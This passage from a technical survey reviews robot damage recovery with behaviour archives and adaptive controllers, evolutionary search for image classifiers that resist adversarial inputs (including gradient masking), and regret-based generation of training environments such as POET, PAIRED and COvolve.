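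The researchers tested in simulation whether recovery depended on using leg contact as the descriptor, which they might have chosen because they expected leg injuries. They tried ten other sets of descriptors, such as body tilt and energy use, and random sets of six from a pool of 63. After 17 trials, the random sets gave a median speed of 0.232 metres per second, against 0.241 for leg contact and 0.204 for the worst of the deliberate choices. The exact choice therefore matters little for this robot. However, people had assembled the pool from sensible measures of walking, and every test removed one leg.

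### What the archive cannot do

The choice mattered more in a second experiment, with an eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The only descriptor was the final position of the gripper, so the archive held one posture for each position. A damaged arm that missed the bin had to find a posture stored for another position that now ended above the bin. This worked in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage. For the other two, it worked in 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have solved the problem were not in the archive.

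Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, point out that all methods that use an archive to recover from damage assume that some of the stored solutions still work. A larger archive makes this more likely but is harder to fill and search.

The robot also has to measure its own performance. The six-legged robot estimated its speed with an onboard depth camera, and the median estimate was 2.2% too low. Sometimes the camera badly underestimated the distance, but this only made the robot reject a good gait. When the robot flipped over, the readings could be off by metres in either direction, so the researchers counted anything below zero or above two metres as zero. If damage disabled the camera, the robot could not compare gaits. The arm relied on an external camera.

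Finally, the robot must survive its trials. A flip that wastes eight seconds on a laboratory floor could destroy the robot on a roof. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, emphasizes that even a harmless trial changes the starting point of the next one. A gait can also work well for a second and then deteriorate. Kim simulated a six-legged robot that started each trial where the last one ended, and used a model to predict how well gaits would work over about 12 seconds. Over 108 damage tasks, this method scored 0.106 higher, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, than a simplified version of Cully and colleagues' method. It scored only 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its original gait, so the simplified method did slightly worse on average than no adaptation.

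Kim's robot chose among only 24 gaits, all generated around the best gait for an intact robot, so this result doesn't settle how well the original method works. It does suggest that careful trials help little when the stored gaits are too alike. Kim's own method also loses part of the original's appeal, because its predictions come from simulations of amputated, fractured and locked legs. Even with these simulations, the quality of the final gaits stayed low after amputations and fractures.

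### Newer archives

The 2015 archive covered only walking forward, but a damaged robot also has to turn to reach a destination. Allard and colleagues describe two earlier extensions. One stores a single gait for each of many directions, so if a gait fails, the robot can no longer move in that direction. The other uses dozens of archives, each evolved for a possible injury or level of friction, which again requires anticipating the damage.

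Allard and colleagues built their archive in layers. The bottom layer stores movements of single legs, the middle layer combines these into short walks, and the top layer combines the walks into longer movements. The robot therefore has several ways to make the same turn without needing a separate gait for every combination. They removed a leg from a real six-legged robot that had never trained with damage, then sent the robot through a maze. In the hardest scenarios, it needed 43% fewer actions than with the best competing method.

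In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-built simulator with a model the robot learned itself. A Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, collected five hours of experience on a real floor and used it to learn a model that predicts its own movements. It then practised a range of gaits in that model. A neural network compressed the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers, which replaced hand-made descriptors. After damage, the robot searched its gaits with Cully and colleagues' trial method. The approach did better than the competing methods in three of five damage scenarios on the real robot, with two runs per scenario, and in five of nine in simulation.

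When a whole leg failed in simulation, though, a rival method with just eight gaits, all close to the best possible speed, tended to do better. Grillotti and colleagues attribute their method's difficulty partly to using a single network to produce all the gaits, which makes many of them depend on the same limbs. Their robot stored 4,096 entries but had fewer real alternatives than that. People still influence the descriptors by choosing which measurements the network receives. Without the rear joints, for example, the robot would probably learn less varied rear-leg movements.

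Some researchers fill the archive during use instead of beforehand. The agent in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) stores specialist controllers while its environment changes and sorts them by the physics it detects, not by how they behave. Others use no archive. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) runs an evolutionary search after the injury, using the robot's model of its own body, and tests this on a six-legged robot that has lost one or two legs. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) measures how far damaged soft robots recover in nine trials with no stored behaviours, which makes it a useful benchmark for judging archives.

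### Controllers that adapt while walking

Reinforcement learning can instead train one controller that changes its behaviour as the robot walks, without a separate search. Most such controllers train on the faults they will meet. The one in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) infers from recent movements whether a joint has lost power, and its developers tested it on flat ground with a real 68-kilogram four-legged robot. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains separate experts for a healthy Go2 and for failure of the left front leg, the left hind leg or both hind legs. When both hind legs fail, the robot has to drag its body. These controllers can start compensating without a series of trial gaits, but their developers had to choose the faults to train on in advance.

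*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) comes closer to what the archive is meant to provide. The researchers trained one controller on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. Its memory spans many seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds in typical earlier controllers, and carries over from one fall to the next. When the researchers locked one knee of a real Go2, it first tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on the other three legs after two to three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. Neither injury was part of the training. On a two-legged robot without ankle motors, the controller fell at first and walked stably on the third attempt.

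These recoveries are much faster than 66 seconds. The controller also doesn't need to measure the robot's walking speed, because it works from the robot's recent movements and commands. But training it took 500 times as much computing power as training a controller for one robot. The designers' choices also matter here, as they do when designers choose an archive's descriptors, because the designers wrote the program that generates the 100,000 bodies. For instance, this program varied the joint limits widely, and a locked knee is similar to a very tight limit.

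Liu and colleagues did not compare their controller with an archive. They report their tests on injured real robots as individual demonstrations, without success rates, whereas Cully and colleagues ran 40 physical experiments for every condition.

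## Evolving network architectures that resist adversarial inputs

The searches described so far changed a controller's weights or gait and left the layout of its network alone. Evolution can change the layout too, and researchers have used this to look for image classifiers that resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, show a photo of a giant panda that a network labels as a poodle after changes too small for a person to notice. (Adversarial prompts do something similar to language models.)

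### How evolution changes a network's structure

Researchers began to evolve network structures in the 1990s, but combining two differently built parents often damaged the offspring. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presented NEAT, a method that dealt with this problem. A NEAT genome lists the network's neurons, connections and connection weights. A mutation can change a weight, connect two neurons or insert a new neuron into an existing connection.

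Combining parents is harder. Two networks with the same three hidden neurons compute the same function even if one genome lists the neurons as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. But a child that takes its first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. Ten neurons can be listed in about 3.6 million orders without changing the function.

NEAT gives each new connection a number when it first appears, and descendants inherit the number as a history marker. Suppose the fitter parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the other parent has 1, 2 and 4. The child takes connections 1 and 2 from either parent at random, and 3 and 5 from the fitter one.

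A new neuron usually makes a network worse until later generations have tuned its weights, and ordinary selection would remove it before then. To protect new neurons, NEAT groups similar genomes into species and divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. A network with fitness 40 in a species of four counts for 10, while one with fitness 90 in a species of thirty counts for 3. NEAT also starts with very simple networks and lets mutations add structure, so the early search has few weights to tune. On a hard pole-balancing problem, NEAT was 25 times faster than an earlier method that evolved structure and 5 times faster than one with a fixed structure. Stanley and Miikkulainen removed each component in turn and found that each was necessary.

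Modern searches for image networks arrange ready-made operations instead of single connections, and gradient descent sets the weights. The main operation, convolution, slides a small filter across the image. In one common design, the network stacks copies of a small block with six internal links. Each link carries one of five operations: a large or small convolution, averaging, an unchanged copy, or nothing. A genome is a list of six choices. A mutation changes one of them, and crossover takes some from each parent. History markers are unnecessary because each position in the list always refers to the same link. The 5⁶ = 15,625 genomes produce only 6,466 different networks, few enough that Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested them all in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*.

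### Clean and adversarial accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network f classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy counts an image only if no permitted change makes the network fail:

R(f) = (1/N) · Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], over all δ with no entry larger than ε

Here xᵢ is one of N images, yᵢ is its correct label, δ is the change, and 1[…] equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R is therefore the fraction of images that the network classifies correctly even under the worst allowed change. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photos in ten categories. Each photo consists of 3,072 colour values, and the usual limit ε on the change to each value is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each change is tiny, but an attacker can choose all 3,072 so that their effects add up.

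Nobody can try every δ. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that survive it, which gives an upper limit on R because the attack may have missed something. The simplest attack, FGSM, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the network's error, and its gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to move each colour value to increase it. A stronger attack, PGD, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved by more than ε. Adversarial training, the standard defence, creates such images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

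A search for robust architectures thus has two goals. Here are three made-up networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 94% | 30% |
| Q | 88% | 45% |
| R | 86% | 40% |

Q beats R on both measures, so there is no reason to choose R. Neither P nor Q beats the other on both, and together they form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. With equal weights, Q has the better average (66.5 against 62). If clean accuracy has four times the weight, P has the better average (81.2 against 79.4). NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, does not need weights set in advance. It keeps candidates on or near the front, giving priority to those in thinly populated parts of it, and the designers make the final choice.

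### NERO-Net

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) searched for architectures that resist attacks without adversarial training. It used only ordinary training for every candidate during the search, so that any resistance would come from the design.

A NERO-Net genome is a variable-length list of units. Between 1 and 30 of them process the image. Most of these consist of two convolutions, and the others shrink the image. Up to five further layers then combine the results. Evolution also chooses the number of filters, the activation functions, the connections and the training settings. A unit can take input from any of the five units before it and does not have to use the one immediately before it. Each generation consists of one parent and four mutated copies, as in the simplest evolution strategies, so NERO-Net does not need to align two parents. The search started from NSGA-Net,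 an architecture from earlier evolutionary work that had shown some resistance to FGSM.

The fitness function combines both goals in one number:

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A)

C is clean accuracy, and A is the share of correctly classified images that remain correct after an FGSM attack with ε = 8/255. With β = 4, F is a harmonic mean in which C has 16 times the weight of A. Because the mean is harmonic, a very small value of A still lowers F sharply. For example, C = 0.95 and A = 0.05 give F = 0.46. Fitness was C alone until the population's average clean accuracy reached 80%.

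Early experiments showed that a network could score 100% on A by giving every image the same label. A network that always answers "cat" labels only a tenth of the images correctly, but no attack changes its answer. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalized any network that gave the same answer for more than 90% of the images.

Valentim and colleagues ran the search five times, with 400 candidates per run. Each candidate trained for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most, so total training time was at most about 1,000 hours. The winner had a clean accuracy of 87.5%, an A of 33.3% and a fitness of 0.80. They then trained this architecture and NSGA-Net for much longer, each ten times with ordinary training and ten times with adversarial training. In the table, the rows for attacks give A, and a dash marks a test with no reported result. AutoAttack is a standard set of four strong attacks.

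| | NSGA-Net, ordinary | NERO-Net, ordinary | NSGA-Net, adversarial | NERO-Net, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 39.7% | 47.9% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50.8% | 44.7% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 47.1% | 40.4% |

With ordinary training, the evolved network resisted FGSM better than NSGA-Net, but PGD defeated both almost completely. With adversarial training, it did worse than the architecture the search started from. It correctly classified 34.0% of images under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. These percentages are of all images, including those misclassified before the attack. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better because it has only 3.4 million weights, while the evolved network has 26.7 million. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested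 it.

The evolved network did better against attacks that limit the overall size of the change to an input instead of the largest change to any one value, although evolution had not selected for resistance to them. After adversarial training, it kept 71.0% of its correct answers under a shortened AutoAttack of this kind, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net.

### MORAS and bi-fidelity search

In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss NERO-Net alongside two earlier searches. They describe evolution in such work as an outer loop around conventional training, which fits all three searches.

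Liu and Jin's search method, MORAS, looks for architectures that resist several kinds of attack. Testing every candidate against five attacks would take too long, so MORAS picks one at random for each candidate. Some attacks do more damage than others, so it measures a candidate's error in standard deviations above or below the average error of 18 hand-designed networks under the same attack. MORAS trained 1,500 architectures adversarially, for 15 rounds each on a fifth of the training images. After fuller training, its most robust network was 84.1% accurate on clean images and 39.7% accurate under PGD, compared with 83.6% and 37.0% for a network found by searching for clean accuracy alone.

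*Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) describes a search that needs even less computation. The candidate architectures inherit their weights from one large, adversarially trained network that contains all of them. The search scores each candidate on a fifth of the validation images and uses a surrogate, a learned model that takes little compute to run, to predict how the candidate would score on all of them. NSGA-II optimizes clean error, adversarial error and the surrogate's prediction as three separate objectives.

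| | MORAS | Bi-fidelity search | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training during the search | Adversarial, separate for each candidate | Adversarial, one shared network | Ordinary, separate for each candidate |
| Attack used for fitness | One of five at random | FGSM | FGSM |
| Size of the search | 1,500 architectures | Three days | 2,000 candidates |
| Strongest final test | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |

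The gains from bi-fidelity search were small. One of its best networks was 53.1% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.9% for ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed network with twice as many weights. When Liu and colleagues retrained six of their evolved architectures on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 categories, five did worse than ResNet-18 under the same attack.

### How much does the architecture contribute?

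Jung and colleagues' dataset gives the best early evidence that architecture matters. All 6,466 networks in it had ordinary training. Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from about 20% to 41%, so arrangement alone could double accuracy. The more robust networks tended to place convolutions one after another. However, these averages include attacks with changes much smaller than 8/255, and ordinary training offers little protection against changes of 8/255.

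In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same architectures adversarially, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. Some architectures were still much better than others, but good ones were easy to find. An evolutionary search guided only by clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.8% when the search was guided by accuracy under PGD. Even random search reached about 47%, and the most robust architecture in the collection reached 48.2%.

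Searching for robustness added so little because the rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under PGD were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.985, although they differed more among the best networks. So the two goals hardly conflict across the architectures in this collection. The conflict comes mainly from training. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of NERO-Net's winner by 9 points and raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.1% to 44.7%, a far larger gain than any choice between reasonable architectures produced in these studies.

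Wu and colleagues' correlations also help explain why NERO-Net's advantage disappeared. Across the 6,466 architectures, accuracy under PGD after adversarial training has a correlation of 0.937 with accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, and 0.970 with clean accuracy after ordinary training. The FGSM accuracy that NERO-Net added to its fitness function therefore predicts final robustness slightly less well than clean accuracy does, at least in this simpler collection.

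### Networks that hide their gradients

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient is useless, even if many changes would fool the network. This problem is called gradient masking. Suppose a designer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10. A very small change to a value almost never alters the rounded result, so the calculated gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The network appears perfectly robust, but an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were absent and use it to find changes that still fool the network.

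A network can also seem robust under FGSM without any such step. For example, it might misclassify an image when its pixel values move by 3 to 5 in the direction of the gradient, but not when they move by 8. FGSM would move straight to 8 and miss the error, while PGD, with steps of 2, would find it at 4. Something like this must happen often in NERO-Net's winner after ordinary training, since nearly half of its correct answers survived FGSM and almost none survived PGD.

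Evolution makes the problem worse because it selects on the score alone. A mutation that distorts the gradient raises accuracy under FGSM just as well as one that makes the network more robust, and it may be easier to find. In Jung and colleagues' results for ε = 1/255, a search guided by FGSM found networks that averaged 69.1% accuracy under FGSM, close to the best possible 69.2%. Under APGD, a stronger form of PGD, the same networks averaged 23.2%, although at least one architecture in the collection reached 54.0%, possibly with lower clean accuracy.

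Valentim and colleagues deliberately chose FGSM, a weaker attack. With ordinary training, a stronger attack would reduce almost every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving almost no differences to select on. MORAS and bi-fidelity search avoid this problem by using adversarial training. A strong attack with a smaller ε could also work, though none of the three used one. Jung and colleagues' networks still differ widely in accuracy under APGD at ε = 1/255.

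Human designers make the same mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six completely and one partly. An ordinary form of adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their warning signs include a single-step attack doing more damage than a many-step one, random changes succeeding where the gradient fails, and an attack with no limit on ε still failing on some images. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a defence can show none of the listed signs and still depend on gradient masking.

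MORAS shows why the final test needs independent attacks. After longer training, its best network scored 59.4% under single-step FGSM and 58.4% under 50-step PGD. The gap was seven points for a hand-designed network in the same comparison. The evolved network's smaller gap may mean that it is robust or that PGD is getting stuck. Liu and Jin also tried images made to fool a different network, but with changes less than a quarter as large, and they did not run AutoAttack, which includes a method that uses no gradients. On NERO-Net's adversarially trained winner, that method and one other together lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is good evidence that the remaining robustness is real.

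### Weather, new objects and new tasks

Fog or low sun can change most pixels in an image by far more than 8 out of 255, so adversarial accuracy does not measure robustness to them. Jung and colleagues tested their networks on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Architectures from an evolutionary search guided by FGSM averaged 56.1% accuracy on these images, and those from a search guided by clean accuracy averaged 56.2%, so selecting for resistance to small pixel changes brought no benefit. The architectures' rankings on different corruptions were also mostly unrelated, so a network that classifies blurred images well may do badly on noisy ones.

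Resistance to small pixel changes does not help a network recognize objects it has no category for. A CIFAR-10 classifier must assign one of ten labels, such as "truck" or "dog", even to a photo of a wheelchair. If it labels the wheelchair "truck", resistance to pixel changes only makes that error more stable. Similarly, if the robot dog's camera network has no category for fencing wire and no output for the risk of getting caught, protecting every pixel against small changes will not add them.

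## Generating training environments that target an agent's weaknesses

Milano and colleagues showed with their cart and poles that varied training conditions make a controller more robust, but they chose those conditions at random. With random selection, many trials use environments that the controller already handles or that no controller could handle. A search algorithm can instead look for environments in which the controller fails now but could learn to succeed.

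### POET: evolving obstacle courses and walkers together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with the walkers that had to cross them. Each walker is a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world. For each course, θ sets the stump height, gap width, height and number of stairs, and ground roughness. A run begins with a flat course and an untrained neural network, then cycles through mutation, training and transfer.

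POET creates new courses by altering the parameters of existing ones in small steps, such as widening the gaps by 0.4 units. It only alters courses whose walkers already score at least 200, which usually means reaching the far end. The parent course's walker then tries each new course, and POET discards those where the walker scores below 50 (too hard for now) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones. In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses active and dropped the oldest to make room.

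Each walker trains only on its own course, using the evolution strategy described earlier with 512 altered copies per step. At regular intervals, POET also tests every walker on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker if one from another course outscores it. In one run, the walker on a flat course had learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

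Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could solve the same courses, where solving means reaching the end with a score of at least 230. They trained new walkers directly on five hard courses that POET had solved, with five attempts at each. The best score on any of them was 39.6. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so these learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles.

The researchers also built a simple curriculum that starts on flat ground and moves the obstacle settings a small step closer to those of the target course each time the walker scores 200. They sorted the target courses into three grades of difficulty. Walkers trained this way often solved courses in the lowest grade, which already had, for example, gaps twice as wide as in the standard version of the task, but they fell well short of solving those in the two higher grades.

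Both comparisons are biased towards POET because the targets were courses that POET had already solved. POET cannot aim at a course chosen by someone else. The curriculum also got only as many training steps as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, whereas a full POET run trained a whole population for about ten days on 256 processor cores. The evidence for transfer is cleaner because that test changed nothing else. With transfer switched off, POET solved no courses of the highest grade in three runs.

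POET's walkers are specialists, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on courses from outside the run. The results show that POET can solve hard problems, but they give little evidence of how robust any one walker is. The obstacle settings also have upper limits, so POET can eventually run out of harder courses.

### Environment design as a game

Dennis and colleagues called the general problem unsupervised environment design. People supply a simulator that has free parameters θ, and a program chooses values of θ to suit the agent's current abilities. One can treat this as a game in which a designer picks θ and the agent picks a controller π to get a high score V(π, θ). The methods differ in the designer's objective.

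In domain randomisation, the designer ignores the agent. A minimax adversary picks the θ with the lowest V(π, θ), so the agent trains for the worst-case score W from the first section. A third kind of designer maximises regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own:

R(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all controllers π′

Suppose the designer can choose among three levels:

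| Level | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The minimax adversary picks the unsolvable level because its score of 0 is the lowest, but the agent learns nothing from it. The regret-based designer picks the hard level, where the agent has the most room to improve. If training raises the agent's score on that level to 0.88, its regret drops to 0.02, and the designer has to find a different level. This process produces a curriculum without anyone having to define "hard".

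POET's limits of 50 and 300 serve a similar purpose, but Dennis and colleagues object that people must set such thresholds by hand and that POET generates and tests many environments that it then discards.

### PAIRED and the guarantee behind it

Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly generated level, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks at once: the designer, the agent the researchers want (the protagonist) and a rival (the antagonist). Both agents play each level several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. PAIRED trains the designer and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it. Both agents score the same on an unsolvable level, so the designer gets no reward for generating one.

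If training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the protagonist minimises its highest regret across all levels. Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a controller chosen by this minimax-regret rule succeeds on every level where success is possible.

For example, suppose every success scores between 0.8 and 1, every failure scores between 0 and 0.1, and some controller succeeds on every solvable level. That controller's regret is at most 0.2 on solvable levels, because both its score and the best possible score lie between 0.8 and 1. On unsolvable levels its regret is at most 0.1. A controller that fails on even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so the rule never chooses it. In general, this argument requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure to be larger than the spread of scores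 within either group. A high average score or a good worst-case score does not guarantee that a controller succeeds on every solvable level.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. There must be a gap between the scores for success and failure, but there may be none if the score is the distance a robot walks. A single controller must also be able to succeed in every level, which is impossible if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. Training must reach the equilibrium, and networks may never do so. Like the average and worst-case scores, the guarantee covers only settings of θ.

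Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on hand-designed mazes not used in training. PAIRED agents did better than agents trained on random levels or by a minimax adversary. During training, the level designer placed the obstacles and the goal, so a test maze is a new arrangement of familiar parts. Such tests are still useful because random placement rarely produces anything like a wall, let alone a maze.

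### Replaying and mutating difficult levels

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes three later methods that do not use a designer network. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret. In each episode, the agent either replays a stored level or tries a new random one, which may then be stored. Robust prioritised level replay uses new levels only to estimate regret and trains the agent only on stored ones. ACCEL adds mutation by making small edits, such as moving an object, to a level the agent has replayed, and it stores the edited level if its regret is high. ACCEL is therefore an evolutionary search over environments with regret as the fitness.

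Furelos-Blanco and colleagues extended these methods to choose a level and an instruction together. The levels are grids with rooms, doors, keys and other objects, and a typical instruction is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Only 2.7% of random combinations were solvable, since an instruction may refer to an object that the level doesn't contain. Agents trained on random combinations solved almost nothing. Robust replay and ACCEL gradually filled their stores with solvable combinations, and agents trained with them did far better, both on random combinations and on 150 hand-designed ones.

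The researchers then restricted the instructions to objects present in the level, which made 83.4% of random combinations solvable. With this change, training on random combinations did as well as the regret-based methods and scored about 92% on the hand-designed problems. In this grid world, most of the regret-based methods' benefit therefore came from filtering out unsolvable problems. The hand-designed problems are demanding, and one requires the agent to leave a door locked because opening it would make the task impossible. However, they use the same kinds of objects and instructions as the training problems.

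Mutation had smaller benefits. ACCEL learned faster at first and did better on the hardest problems, but its final average was similar to that of robust replay. A version that started with single-room levels containing one object, and added all further complexity through edits, performed about as well. Mutation size mattered more. ACCEL normally made 7 to 10 edits at a time, and performance fell by about 40% when it made only one.

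### Why estimated regret can mislead or stall

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they need another estimate of the best possible score. A common choice is the highest score that the agent has ever achieved on the level. The estimated regret is then

R̂ = (1/T) · Σ (Rmax − vₜ)

where Rmax is that highest score, vₜ is the agent's own prediction of its score at time t, and T is the length of the episode.

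This estimate can be too low or too high. If the agent has never scored above 0.2 on the hard level in the example and correctly predicts 0.2, the estimate is 0, although the true regret is 0.7. The method therefore treats a very useful level as unsolvable. PAIRED makes the same mistake when the antagonist fails too. If a coin toss decides whether the agent scores 0 or 1, its best score is 1 and its prediction is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.5, although no controller could do better on average. According to Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, other researchers have found that common estimates follow the agent's success rate and not its true regret.

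Training can stall even when the estimates are exact. Suppose the exit is behind the left door in one level and behind an identical right door in another, and the agent has time to open only one. The best possible score is 1 on each level, but an agent that cannot tell the levels apart can do no better than 0.5 on both, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. A designer that always picks the level with the highest regret will keep returning to these two and neglect a third with a regret of 0.3, even if the agent could master that one quickly. High-regret levels may also be near copies of one another, so researchers have proposed scores that reward novelty or diversity instead.

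Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, avoid estimating regret. Their designer observes the agent's scores on a fixed set of evaluation environments. Its reward is the total improvement in those scores after each round of training, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. They designed the method for limited training time, and report better results than ACCEL and PAIRED under that restriction. However, they generated their test environments at random from the simulator's own parameters, so the tests only measure how well the agent performs within the training range.

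### Choosing the opponent along with the environment

In a competitive game, the opponent is part of the agent's surroundings too. An opponent that is easy to beat in an open arena may be dangerous in a maze. The following made-up table gives the agent's regret for each combination:

| | Maze | Open arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Opponent B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Opponent A has a higher average regret than opponent B (0.5 against 0.3), and the maze has a higher average regret than the open arena (0.45 against 0.35). A designer that chose the opponent and the environment separately would therefore combine A with the maze, for a regret of 0.4. Two other combinations have higher regret: A in the open arena (0.6) and B in the maze (0.5).

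MAESTRO, which Samvelyan presents in the thesis mentioned earlier, searches for such combinations directly. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the agent has high regret against that opponent. The agent then trains on opponent-environment pairs from these stores. As training went on, the levels in a laser-tag game gained walls and the tracks in a car-racing game gained sharp turns.

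Samvelyan evaluated the agents on laser-tag levels designed by people and on tracks from an existing Formula 1 benchmark, and reports that the method makes agents more robust and more general. The tracks are the more independent test because their layouts come from outside MAESTRO's own generator. They still belong to the same racing game, so the physics and the controls are familiar. (The thesis's football search, MADRID, also uses regret.)

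### Environments and opponents written by language models

In all these methods, θ is a list of settings that people defined in advance. A language model can instead write the environment as a program, which allows a much wider range of new structures. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the controllers in Python. They applied the method to grid mazes with keys and locked doors, navigation among obstacles and a driving simulator.

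In each round, the model proposes several modified controllers for the current level, and COvolve keeps the best. It then runs all the controllers on all the levels so far and records the success rates in a payoff matrix. Here is a made-up matrix with two of each:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Controller 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mixture: 30% controller 1, 70% controller 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

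The mixture picks one controller at random at the start of each episode. If it picks controller 1 with probability p, its success rate is 0.4 + 0.5p on level 1 and 0.7 − 0.5p on level 2. The lower of these two rates is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.3. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. At the end of the round, the language model proposes modified levels, and COvolve keeps the one on which the mixture does worst.

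This makes the designer a minimax adversary, which would normally tend to produce unsolvable levels. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this with code that checks whether a solution exists. This check is simple for a maze but would be much harder for a legged robot, because proving that a slope is climbable may require a controller that can climb it.

The levels became steadily more complex. The mazes gained dense walls and several locked doors, the navigation maps gained narrow corridors, and the driving scenes filled with vehicles that braked abruptly or ran red lights. The language model failed to write a controller for the hardest level of each kind without the intermediate levels, much as direct training had failed on POET's courses. The mixture also kept its success rate on earlier levels better than the latest controller did.

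Sygkounas and colleagues ran held-out tests on standard environments built by other developers. On three mazes, the mixture and the latest controller both succeeded every time, so these tests show no benefit from the equilibrium. The mazes were also simpler than the evolved levels. The best maze controller was a route-planning program that saw the whole map and recalculated its path at every step. A correct planner of this kind should solve new layouts anyway.

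In the harder driving test, controllers that had evolved in one simulated town had to drive in another with sharper turns, narrower lanes and more intersections. The mixture scored 0.71 out of 1 and the latest controller 0.62, but with only two runs the difference could be due to chance. A mixture with equal shares for all controllers scored 0.13. The navigation task had no standard test environments, so its results cover only levels that COvolve generated.

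*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write opponents for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the language model mutates programs, and MAP-Elites stores them by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. To win a round, a program has to do well in a battle with all previous winners.

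The researchers first ran single rounds, evolving a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Between them, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written programs, but each one beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so most had over-fitted to the opponent they trained against. In runs with many rounds, the winners became more general, beating or tying with a growing share of 317 human-written programs. Using up to ten earlier winners as opponents in each round, instead of one, also led to 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

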